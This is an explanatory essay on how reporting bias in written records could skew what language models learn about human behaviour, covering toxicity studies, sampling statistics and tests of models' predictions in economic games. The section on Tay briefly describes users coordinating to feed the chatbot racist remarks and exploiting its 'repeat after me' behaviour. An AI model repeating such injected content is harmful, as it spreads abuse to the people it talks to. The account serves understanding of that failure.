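Most people online write very little. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the quarter of American adult TikTok users who post the most produce 98 percent of the group's public videos. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues) describes the same pattern in political discussion across platforms and cultures. A text predictor learns nothing from someone who reads an angry thread and doesn't reply.

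The people who write the most also tend to be ruder. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) collected 260 million comments that some 6.2 million users posted on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The busiest tenth of commenters wrote half of them. Kim and Noh used a language model to classify a sample of the comments as civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) or hateful (attacks on social groups, such as women or a religion).

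| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40 percent | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10 percent, without the top 1 percent | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1 percent | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

A comment from the most active 1 percent of commenters was 2.6 times as likely to be hateful as one from the least active group. But if everyone had commented as the least active 40 percent did, 39 percent of the comments would still have been uncivil or hateful. *Online discussions*, the Max Planck Society's account of a study of who speaks up online, recommends a cap on comments per person, but a cap would therefore have improved the Naver pages only somewhat. The least active commenters aren't typical Koreans either, since a news story provoked each of them into commenting at least once.

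Reddit looks far milder than Naver. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) applied a Google classifier to 18 months of English-language comments and found that 0.8 percent were toxic, a category that covers insults, threats and sexual harassment. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' definitions. Kumar and colleagues set a strict threshold because they preferred missing some toxic comments to flagging innocent ones, while Kim and Noh counted ordinary rudeness.

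The accounts that posted the toxic comments made up 3.1 percent of all accounts but wrote a third of everything on the site. They posted about 559 million comments, of which only 14 million, or one in forty, were toxic. Kumar and colleagues classify 71 percent of these accounts as "occasional abusers", who posted only a handful of toxic comments each but together wrote 71 percent of the toxic comments. Most of the abuse seems to have come from people who commented a lot and sometimes lost their temper.

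Other measurements also give low rates of toxicity per comment. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) uses a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the 95th percentile was below 0.3. Researchers commonly call a comment toxic above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7.

A low rate of toxic language does not mean that the writers are behaving well. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) examines 56.3 million posts by accounts that took part in governments' influence campaigns. Only 1.53 percent of the posts were toxic, although a third of the operators had posted something toxic at least once. The rest would pass for civil conversation but were still part of an attempt to manipulate people, and a toxicity classifier can't detect lies that are politely worded.

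Raw totals can mislead in the other direction. In 2017 Facebook reported that content from a Russian troll operation had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*, that content made up about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

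### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a young American and to learn from its conversations. Unlike the commenters on Naver and Reddit, some of the people who talked to Tay knew that it might learn from them, and they organised on message boards to feed it racist and sexist remarks. Within a day Tay was posting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

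Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a popular but weak example of a machine that learned how awful people are. Users found that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me", so some of its worst messages were copied rather than learned. Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, and said that some 40 million people were using it happily. Chinese users had different rules to follow and perhaps different expectations, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Tay failed more because of who used it and what they wanted than because of what most people say to a chatbot.

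A small group can dominate a system that learns from whoever is talking to it that day, but would find it much harder to change the overall proportions in a collection of billions of web pages, most of which people wrote for other purposes.

### Invented people

Training collections also contain novels and film scripts, whose plots depend on something going wrong. If a detective series set in a quiet village of 3,000 people has five murders a year, the village's murder rate is 167 per 100,000 people, nearly thirty times the world's homicide rate.

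Fiction is less misleading than this arithmetic suggests. The murder in a detective novel stands out because the other villagers don't commit murders, and most of the book shows them answering questions, making tea and being shocked. Novelists also describe small movements that newspapers don't report, which may be one reason "blinked" appears in web text at all. Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre. A learner could allow for what each genre exaggerates, but only if it could tell genres apart, such as a thriller from a court record.

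### What the filters remove

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much toxic material was in two collections of web pages, the one OpenAI had used to train its early model GPT-2 and a public imitation of that collection. A classifier rated 4.3 percent of the documents in OpenAI's collection and 2.1 percent of those in the imitation as toxic. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for, so these figures don't apply to the web as a whole.

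Developers usually remove some of this material before training. The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list had excluded 42 percent of the documents that appeared to be in African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in the English associated with white Americans.

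Filters that use a list of banned words remove text containing bad language, which is a poor indicator of bad conduct. They remove a birthday message with an affectionate swearword but keep an encyclopedia article about a massacre and a polite letter threatening a tenant with eviction. This makes people look more polite than they are, but it isn't obvious that it makes them look kinder.

### Records that flatter

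Some distortions clearly favour people. For *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias* (2015), Peter Dodds and colleagues collected the most common words in ten languages from sources such as books, news, film subtitles, song lyrics and Twitter. Native speakers rated how happy each word made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9. In every language and type of source, the ratings leaned towards the happy end.

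The mostly positive vocabulary that Dodds and colleagues found counts against the view that written language is mostly a record of misery, but it doesn't show that people mostly write about good deeds. The raters saw single words without their context, so "love" counts as a happy word even in a divorce petition. Gordon and Van Durme were interested in which events people mention, and writing with a mostly positive vocabulary can still mention murders far more often than hugs.

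The web counts are also skewed towards success. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People describe themselves favourably too. Catalina Toma, Jeffrey Hancock and Nicole Ellison (2008) measured the height and weight of 80 online daters, checked their ages, and compared the results with their dating profiles. Four in five had lied about at least one of the three, mostly by a small amount. Few people mention in a profile that they are rude, and they probably have more room to exaggerate their kindness because it can't be measured like height or weight.

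Private cruelty leaves even less of a record than private kindness, because the person responsible has a reason to hide it and the victim may be afraid to speak. In the European Union survey, only about 14 percent of women who had experienced violence by a partner had reported the most serious incident to the police. If victims reported 14 percent of the 200 assaults a year in our example town, all of them between partners, the police would know of 28. The true number of reports would probably be lower, since the 14 percent refers to the worst incident and people are less likely to report the others. The local paper might cover one or two. A model trained on every page of that paper would have plenty of data on strangers who rob petrol stations but almost none on the most common violence in the town.

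So the record overrepresents some bad conduct and leaves out some of the worst. No single adjustment, such as counting every kind act a thousand times, could correct both errors.

Video would avoid some of these problems, but people may behave better when they know that a camera is on. The evidence for this is mixed. In Rialto, California, Barak Ariel and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned body cameras to police shifts, and officers used force about half as often on the shifts with cameras. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock (2019) ran a much larger trial, with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., and found no detectable effect. Security cameras made no meaningful difference to the pattern in the lost-wallet experiment either. People may soon forget about a camera, or they may already have been behaving much as they would on camera. In either case, video would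 be more useful for training a machine, but it would still omit what happens after somebody switches the camera off.

### People who learn from the same records

People also learn about strangers largely from news, stories and online posts, so their beliefs give some indication of how such records affect a learner. People judge crime trends badly. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of the 27 surveys Gallup has conducted since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, even though crime rates fell a lot over that period.

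The news may be part of the explanation. In a 2024 Pew survey, 33 percent of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely got any. But people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to follow crime news and to worry, so the survey can't show how much of the worry comes from the news.

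Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023), in *The Illusion of Moral Decline*, found a similar mistake about morality in general. They gathered surveys from at least 60 countries, some from as early as 1949, in which people said that others were becoming less kind, honest and good. They then looked at surveys that asked about the present, such as whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before. The answers had hardly changed over time, although they should have got worse if people had really been getting worse for 70 years.

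People in 1965 and 2020 may have meant different things by respect, and a real decline could be hidden if people came to expect less. Behaviour in experiments helps somewhat, because it doesn't depend on what anybody means by a word. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) pooled 511 studies in which Americans played cooperation games between 1956 and 2017, and found that cooperation between strangers had risen slightly.

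Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to a combination of two biases. The first is that people see and hear more about others' bad conduct than their good conduct, which makes the present look bad. This alone would make people think that humanity is bad, but not that it is getting worse. The second is that the emotional effect of bad memories fades faster than that of good ones, so the past seems better than it was. There is no particular reason to expect the second bias in a language model, which has no fading memories, but it does take in the same skewed information.

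If the explanation is right, people should see less decline in their friends and relatives than in strangers, because they have plenty of direct evidence about the people they know. Mastroianni and Gilbert found this in the surveys, and in some cases people thought that those they knew well had improved. A text predictor has no such direct evidence to compare with what it reads.

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs about online conduct against Kumar's Reddit data. Participants guessed that a little over 40 percent of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment; the actual figure was 3.1 percent. They also guessed that 47 percent of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with 8.5 percent in the study they had read about. A misunderstanding of "toxic" doesn't explain the error. In one of the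 paper's studies, participants were very good at identifying the comments the classifier had flagged, yet all but eight of the 185 gave an overestimate.

How much people overestimate depends on the threshold for toxicity. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Reddit data with the loosest definition they tried, 33.1 percent of accounts had posted something toxic, and the public's guess was only about eight percentage points too high. The 33.1 percent is inflated, because Kumar and colleagues had checked such comments by hand and found that, outside the accounts they had already identified as abusive, most comments flagged at the looser thresholds weren't toxic. The true share is probably between the strict and loose estimates, and the public's guess is higher than both.

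The participants were much closer when they guessed that the toxic accounts wrote 38 percent of everything on Reddit. The actual figure was 33 percent. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that people have a fair idea of how much toxic material there is but greatly overestimate how many people write it. If so, people are mistaking a share of comments for a share of people. A machine could make the same mistake with text without its authors' names, because nothing in the text would show whether a thousand insults came from a thousand people or from ten.

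In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues told some participants the true figures and gave others a short history of Reddit to read. Those who learned the figures felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow Americans, but they were no less cynical than the others and no more trusting of people in general. The correction was brief and mostly about one website, so it may have been too little to change a view formed over many years.

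## Correcting for a biased sample

A machine that learns from a skewed record might still get people right if its developers could correct for the skew. Collecting more of the same text doesn't work, because the new text is skewed in the same way. Adjusting the totals can work, but only if the developers already know how skewed the record is.

### The odds in the record

Suppose the people of a town perform a million acts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. Suppose also that they record in writing one in 10 of the harmful acts but only one in 10,000 of the benign ones, because acts like returning a ladder don't seem interesting enough to write about. The record then contains 100 harmful acts and about 100 benign ones. A machine that estimated the share of harmful acts by counting those in the record would get about half, when the true share is 0.1 percent.

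The general rule is simplest in terms of *odds*, which here means the number of harmful acts divided by the number of benign ones. Let *H* and *B* be the true numbers of harmful and benign acts, and let *r*(H) and *r*(B) be their recording rates. The record contains *H* × *r*(H) harmful acts and *B* × *r*(B) benign ones, so:

odds in the record = (*H* / *B*) × (*r*(H) / *r*(B))

The odds in the record equal the true odds times the ratio of the recording rates. In the town, the true odds are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.0001, or 1,000. The odds in the record are therefore 1,000 to 999, or almost even.

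As with Gawdat's married couples, more text doesn't help. If people wrote about everything twice as often, both recording rates would double, but their ratio and the odds in the record would stay the same.

The rule also works backwards, since dividing the odds in the record by the ratio gives the true odds. If the record is evenly split between harmful and harmless acts and the ratio is 1,000, then about one act in 1,000 was harmful. But a reader who thinks the ratio is 100 will infer about one in 100 from the same record, and a reader who thinks it is 10,000 will infer about one in 10,000. Nothing in the record shows which ratio is right.

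### Car crashes and plane crashes

Estimating a real ratio requires counting the events themselves as well as mentions of them. For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme took the event count from American transport statistics for 2006 and the mention count from the same trillion words of web text they used for murders and hugs.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 |
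| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A plane crash drew about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. There were some 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but the text mentions car crashes only about three times as often. (One crash can produce thousands of mentions, so these are not strictly recording rates, but the odds rule works the same way with mentions per event.)

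The figure of 18,000 is rough. The crashes all happened in one country in one year, while the mentions come from text written over many years about crashes anywhere, including fictional ones. This would cancel out if it inflated both counts equally, but it probably inflates the count for plane crashes more, since people still write about air disasters from the 1970s but not about minor car accidents from then. The search also covered only phrases like "car crash" and "car accident", so it missed accounts worded differently, such as "I hit a tree".

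The number of plane crashes also looks too low. Private aircraft in the United States have more than a thousand accidents a year, so the figure of 83 probably covers only airlines. If the true number were 1,500, the ratio would fall to about 1,000, which is still a very large distortion.

Nobody has a table like this for kindness and cruelty. If everyone gives one hug a month, the word counts for "murdered" and "hugged" imply that a murder gets nearly a million times as many mentions as a hug. If everyone gives one a day, the ratio is nearly 30 million. Choosing between these ratios requires knowing how often people hug, which is the sort of fact we were supposed to learn from the text. Borrowing a ratio from another kind of event doesn't solve the problem, because ratios vary widely even among crashes. A motorcycle crash drew under seven times as many mentions as a car crash, while a plane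 crash drew 18,000 times as many.

### Ten million records or 400

The examples so far have had enormous ratios, and it would be natural to think that a slight bias does little harm in a very large sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that it can do a great deal. He derived an exact formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population:

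error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that gets into the sample, and *ρ* is the correlation between getting into the sample and having the trait. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two are unrelated. The trait's standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much the trait varies. For a trait that an act either has or lacks, such as being harmful, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true share of acts that have it.

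To derive the formula above, we score each act in the population 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The sample average minus the population average then equals the covariance between the trait and these scores, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It holds however acts get into the sample, provided the records of them are accurate.

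Suppose that 10 percent of a billion acts are harmful, that 1 percent of all acts are recorded, and that the correlation is 0.005. The square root of 0.99/0.01 is 9.95, and *σ* is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.3, about 0.015, so the rate in the record is about 11.5 percent.

The error of 1.5 percentage points from ten million records is about what a random sample of 400 acts would typically give, since √(0.1 × 0.9/400) is also 0.015. So the ten million records contain about as much information about the rate as 400 random ones. Somebody who mistook them for a random sample would claim a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, and would be wrong by nearly eighty times that margin. Meng summarises this problem as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" and calls it the Big Data Paradox.

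Very little bias is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, the correlation is that size when 1.15 percent of harmful acts get into the record, compared with 0.98 percent of other acts, a ratio of 1.17. In the town where the ratio was 1,000, the correlation is about 0.22, and the record is less informative than one act chosen at random. That act would almost certainly be benign, and an observer who concluded from it that nobody ever does harm would underestimate the rate of harm by only 0.1 percentage points.

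For a given correlation, the error in the formula shrinks as *f* grows, and it disappears when the sample includes everyone. Meng would trust a dataset covering 80 percent of a population over a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate, unless the correlation in the larger dataset was more than about 26 times that in the survey. But the correlation can change as the sample grows. If both recording rates double in the example above, *f* rises to 2 percent, the correlation rises to about 0.007, and the estimate is still 11.5 percent. No collection of text comes close to covering 80 percent of human conduct. If eight billion people have 20 interactions a day, they have about 58 trillion a year. Ten billion web pages, each describing a different interaction, would cover less than 0.02 percent of them.

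Nobody can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because the sample contains none of the acts that were left out. Meng could estimate a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 survey only because the election results showed how many people had voted for Trump.

His formula is about averages, so it doesn't prove that a language model must misjudge people. A model that understood why people write things down might do better than a tally. It would still need some information about what people leave out.

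### A test with vaccines

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, tested Meng's ideas on a question with a known answer. In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a Covid vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses gave the researchers an independent figure.

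The largest of the three surveys, run with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April, its estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by mid-May it overestimated the share of adults who were vaccinated by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. The smallest survey, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses per round and was off by about 4 points. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

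The official count may also be slightly wrong, but even if it were off by 5 percent, the Facebook survey would still be 14 to 20 points too high. A later study of vaccination in India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent, compared with 14 percent for one with 2,700.

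To correct for bias, the American surveys gave extra weight to answers from groups that were underrepresented among their respondents, such as certain age groups. The Census Bureau also adjusted for race and education, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. The remaining bias must have come from something else, and Bradley and colleagues suggest politics and rural residence. They also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. So most of the smaller survey's accuracy came from how Ipsos found its respondents. Ipsos had recruited them by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access.

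Small surveys aren't always accurate, however. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. The people who ran all of these surveys at least wanted a representative sample, unlike the people who wrote the web.

### Weighting each record

The usual way to correct a known bias is *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each record by one divided by the rate at which acts of its kind are recorded. In the town where people write about one harmful act in 10 and one benign act in 10,000, each harmful record counts as 10 acts and each benign record as 10,000. The 100 harmful records become 1,000 acts and the roughly 100 benign records become about a million, which matches the true proportions.

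The correction works only if the analyst has the right rates. If the analyst believes that people write about one benign act in 1,000, the benign records add up to only 100,000 acts, and harm seems ten times as common as it is. Large weights also magnify small errors in the data, so one invented good deed would count as 10,000 real ones. Meng notes that for nearly all large datasets not designed as samples, analysts don't know even the approximate rates.

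Weighting can't correct for acts that nobody records, because there is no record to weight. Suppose that half of the town's 1,000 harmful acts happen in the street, where people record one in five, and the other half happen at home, where nobody records any. Overall, people record one harmful act in 10, so an analyst who gives every harmful record a weight of 10 will get the correct total of 1,000. But all of the records describe acts in the street, so the machine would be wrong about who does the harm.

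### Evidence from outside the record

The information missing from a biased sample has to come from another source, such as official statistics. From June 2021, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC weighted their survey responses so that the share of vaccinated people matched the CDC's count. This removes the error on vaccination by design, but doesn't guarantee accuracy on the survey's other questions. A developer could make the same correction for homicide, which governments count fairly well, but there are no official counts of favours.

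Official records also have gaps. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, give the example of burglary figures that come from insurance claims. Poorer households are less likely to have insurance or alarms. Burglaries of uninsured homes don't appear, so the data would show a group of homes without alarms that are apparently never burgled, and an analyst might conclude that alarms are of little use. Statisticians can fit a model that allows for two kinds of zero, one for homes with no burglary and one for homes with no way of reporting one. Basiri and Brunsdon think this would solve only part of the problem.

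Victim surveys can fill some of these gaps because interviewers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for victims to come forward. They can also supply a recording rate. In the European Union survey, 14 percent of victims of partner violence had told the police about the worst incident. If that rate held for every such assault, the true number would be the number known to the police divided by 0.14. But victims may also hide the violence from interviewers, in which case the true number is higher.

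Another method is to sample moments instead of events, as Hofmann and colleagues did. A dull hour is as likely to be sampled as a dramatic one, so interesting acts aren't overrepresented as they are in text. But people can still answer dishonestly, and catching anything rare requires a very large sample.

Text contains a few clues to how often people do ordinary things. Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, had a program search for complaints like "Bob hasn't slept in two days", which presuppose a normal frequency. The program combined these with other clues, such as "every week", and sorted activities into those that people do hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly. Two judges rated 200 of its conclusions from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), and the average was about 2.5. Always guessing "daily" for a wider set of activities scored 3.1 with one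 judge and 3.5 with the other, so the program was better than guessing, but not by much. It also can't estimate the frequency of acts that follow no schedule, such as helping a stranger or betraying a friend.

An analyst who can't find the recording rates can still give a range for the true share of harmful acts, but without assumptions about the unrecorded acts, that range is nearly useless. If a record covers 1 percent of all acts and 11.5 percent of the recorded acts are harmful, the true share could be as low as about 0.1 percent, if every unrecorded act was benign, or as high as about 99.1 percent, if every one was harmful.

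If we assume that people are at least as likely to write about a harmful act as about a benign one, the true share of harmful acts can't be higher than the share in the record, which is 11.5 percent. This is probably the best statistical argument for thinking that a machine could learn from text that people are mostly decent. The assumption is reasonable for robbery and murder, but it may well be false for lies and violence at home, which people try to hide. If it is false, the record sets no upper limit.

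### Acts that nobody has seen

Even a random sample gives little information about very rare acts. In the town of 10,000 adults with 200 assaults a year, one interaction in 365,000 is an assault. Someone who watched 20,000 interactions chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing no assaults, but it would be wrong to conclude that the townspeople never attack each other.

Doctors have the same difficulty with new operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates for surgeons a rule that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval.

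If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a rate close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. The town observer's 20,000 peaceful interactions are compatible with an assault rate as high as 3 in 20,000, about 55 times the true rate. To be confident that the rate was no higher than one in 365,000, the observer would have to watch about 1.1 million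 interactions without seeing an assault.

The observations also have to be independent. We learn a lot about one household from three thousand peaceful dinners there, but very little about the town. Basiri and Brunsdon add that for a biased sample, *n* should be the number of random observations that would be equally informative. Ten million records with no assaults seem to limit the assault rate to 3 in ten million. If they are only as informative as 400 random observations, the limit is 3 in 400, or 0.75 percent.

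Drug companies face a similar choice when a side effect appears only after a medicine goes on sale. They could divide the number of reports by the number of patients, but doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows what fraction of cases they report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the regulatory guidance advises against estimating frequency from these reports. It tells companies to apply the 3/*n* rule to the trials in which the side effect did not occur, even though this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

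Using an upper limit is not always cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening test for a rare metabolic disorder. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the 3/*n* limit as the false-positive rate exaggerated how often the test was wrong, and so made the disorder look less likely. It gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3 percent using the paper's best estimate of the rate.

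Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a *prior*, the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. In one of their examples, a new dye for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the reaction rate. But the old dye caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and an analyst who expects the new one to be roughly similar gets an upper limit of 0.11 percent from the same data. Two machines that had watched the same few thousand harmless encounters could likewise reach upper limits for how often people attack each other that differ by a factor of 16, only because they started from different assumptions about people.

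## What language models have learned about how people behave

The third premise is that the learner gets the frequencies in its data right. Because of reporting bias, a language model could do this for text and still be wrong about the world.

### What next-word prediction is calibrated to

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come next. Suppose an opening is followed by "honest" in 30 percent of the documents that contain it and by "crooked" in the other 70 percent. If a model gives "honest" a probability of *q* and "crooked" the rest, its average penalty is −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.3.

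A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. A perfect text predictor would be calibrated to how often things happen in documents. Hardly anyone writes "The cashier counted out my change and" unless something worth reporting happened next, so perhaps a third of the written continuations are about wrong change, even if cashiers make a mistake only once in 500 sales. The predictor would score best by predicting a third, and worse if it corrected for reporting bias and predicted one in 500.

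The same model also has to predict other kinds of text. A sentence that begins "The world's homicide rate per 100,000 people in 2021 was about" should continue with 5.8, and counting the murders in novels doesn't help predict that number. Text also contains the presuppositions that Gordon and Van Durme described, and explanations, such as a criminology lecture on why newspapers make crime look common. A perfect predictor would therefore know how often people commit murder as well as how often they write about it.

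Which of the two numbers affects a model's answer depends on the kind of document the question resembles. The opening of a thriller calls for the first number, and a row in a statistical yearbook calls for the second. Most practical questions about people resemble neither. If someone asks a model whether to trust a new lodger, next-word training doesn't ensure that the yearbook figure affects the answer.

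### Early models exaggerated rare events

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used American statistics to estimate how often in a lifetime a person does things such as breathe, eat and get arrested. Then they had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___". BERT's most likely completion was "killed", at 7.5 percent, followed by "married", at 6.6 percent.

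The models corrected some of the bias. They gave some probability to every action on the list, including those the word counts missed, and they estimated blinking and eating better than the counts did. But they did worse on breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the overall distance from real life with a statistic that is zero for a perfect match. The word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77.

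Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in their training text. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the word counts came from a separate Google collection, not from the models' training text. BERT was trained on text that included Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, and they suggest this as a reason why it overestimated dying. The test was also about text, and even a perfect text predictor would fail it, because hardly anybody writes "The person is breathing".

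They also tried to use presuppositions. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people who crash into trees usually get hurt. Adding such statements to a multiple-choice test of cause and effect should have helped the models, but it lowered the scores of four out of five, apparently because the word "not" had little effect on them. Later models handle negation much better, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

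### Asking for a rate

The most direct test of the third premise is to ask a model how people behave in a situation where researchers have already measured what people do. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, did something close to this with 20 models and the Trust Game. Two players start with $10 each. Player A sends some of his money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and B decides how much to send back. In a meta-analysis of games between people, B returned 37.2 percent of the tripled money on average. At that rate, if A sends all $10, B receives $30 and returns about $11.

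A breaks even when B returns one third of what B receives, so trusting a stranger in this game pays, but only slightly. If a model predicted that B would return 30 percent, it would also predict that A loses a dollar by sending everything. A small error in predicting behaviour can therefore reverse the advice based on that prediction.

To estimate each model's prior, Yan and colleagues showed it the results of five games and asked what share B would return in the next one. They then generated five new games from its prediction, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times so that the starting data would no longer influence the answer.

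To see why the method works, suppose that a model's prior estimate is a return of 40 percent, and that each prediction gives this estimate a quarter of the weight and the five games the rest. If the games start at 90 percent, the first prediction is 77.5 percent, the second is about 68 percent, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 40 percent. After 30 rounds the starting point hardly matters. The method assumes that the model combines its prior estimate with the evidence in roughly this way.

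GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, produced two separate peaks, as if for two kinds of player. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted that people would return less than they do. Models look charitable in other tests, but not all of them overestimate how much people repay trust.

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much of it to give away. A meta-analysis of 616 experiments with the game found that players gave away 28.3 percent on average. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) asked GPT-4 to predict how the gifts were distributed. GPT-4 correctly predicted three peaks, but its percentages were imprecise.

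Psychologists and economists have also published results from both games many times. A model that predicts these results well may have learned how people behave, or it may only have learned what the papers reported. This difference matters for the third premise because nobody has published a rate for most of what people do.

Models can misjudge people's rationality as well as their kindness. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. For example, somebody who cared only about the average payout would choose a coin flip for $110, which is worth $55, over a certain $50. Many people take the $50. Liu and colleagues also found that people make the same mistake when they interpret each other's choices, so a model could have learned it from what people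 write.

### Why did Dr Bauer report his colleague?

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied the motives that models attribute to people. They used a scenario from earlier research by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In the four versions of the story, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

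Respondents then rated twelve statements about Bauer on a scale from 1 to 6. Three were about duty (he "wanted to do the right thing"), three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about intent to harm, such as wanting to humiliate someone. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked people these questions in two studies. Wu and Shi used the answers of 125 people from the study that presented the events as first-hand knowledge and 742 from the study that presented them as something respondents had heard about.

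The main model was the post-trained version of Gemma 4 12B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. For each version of the story, Wu and Shi gave it 200 invented respondents, with ages and genders in the same proportions as the human sample. They told it to answer as each person would, so the task was partly to predict people's answers. They also put the same questions to four of Anthropic's Claude models, and compared Gemma and the Claude models with five other models from an earlier study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

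The table gives the difference between the models' average ratings and people's when Bauer reported the fraud. (Gemma's range for intent to harm also covers the version in which he kept quiet.)

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
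| Intent to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

The results for duty were less uniform. Gemma's ratings of Bauer's sense of duty agreed with people's when he went to the compliance office but were 1.36 points higher when he went to the press. When he kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on both duty and concern for others.

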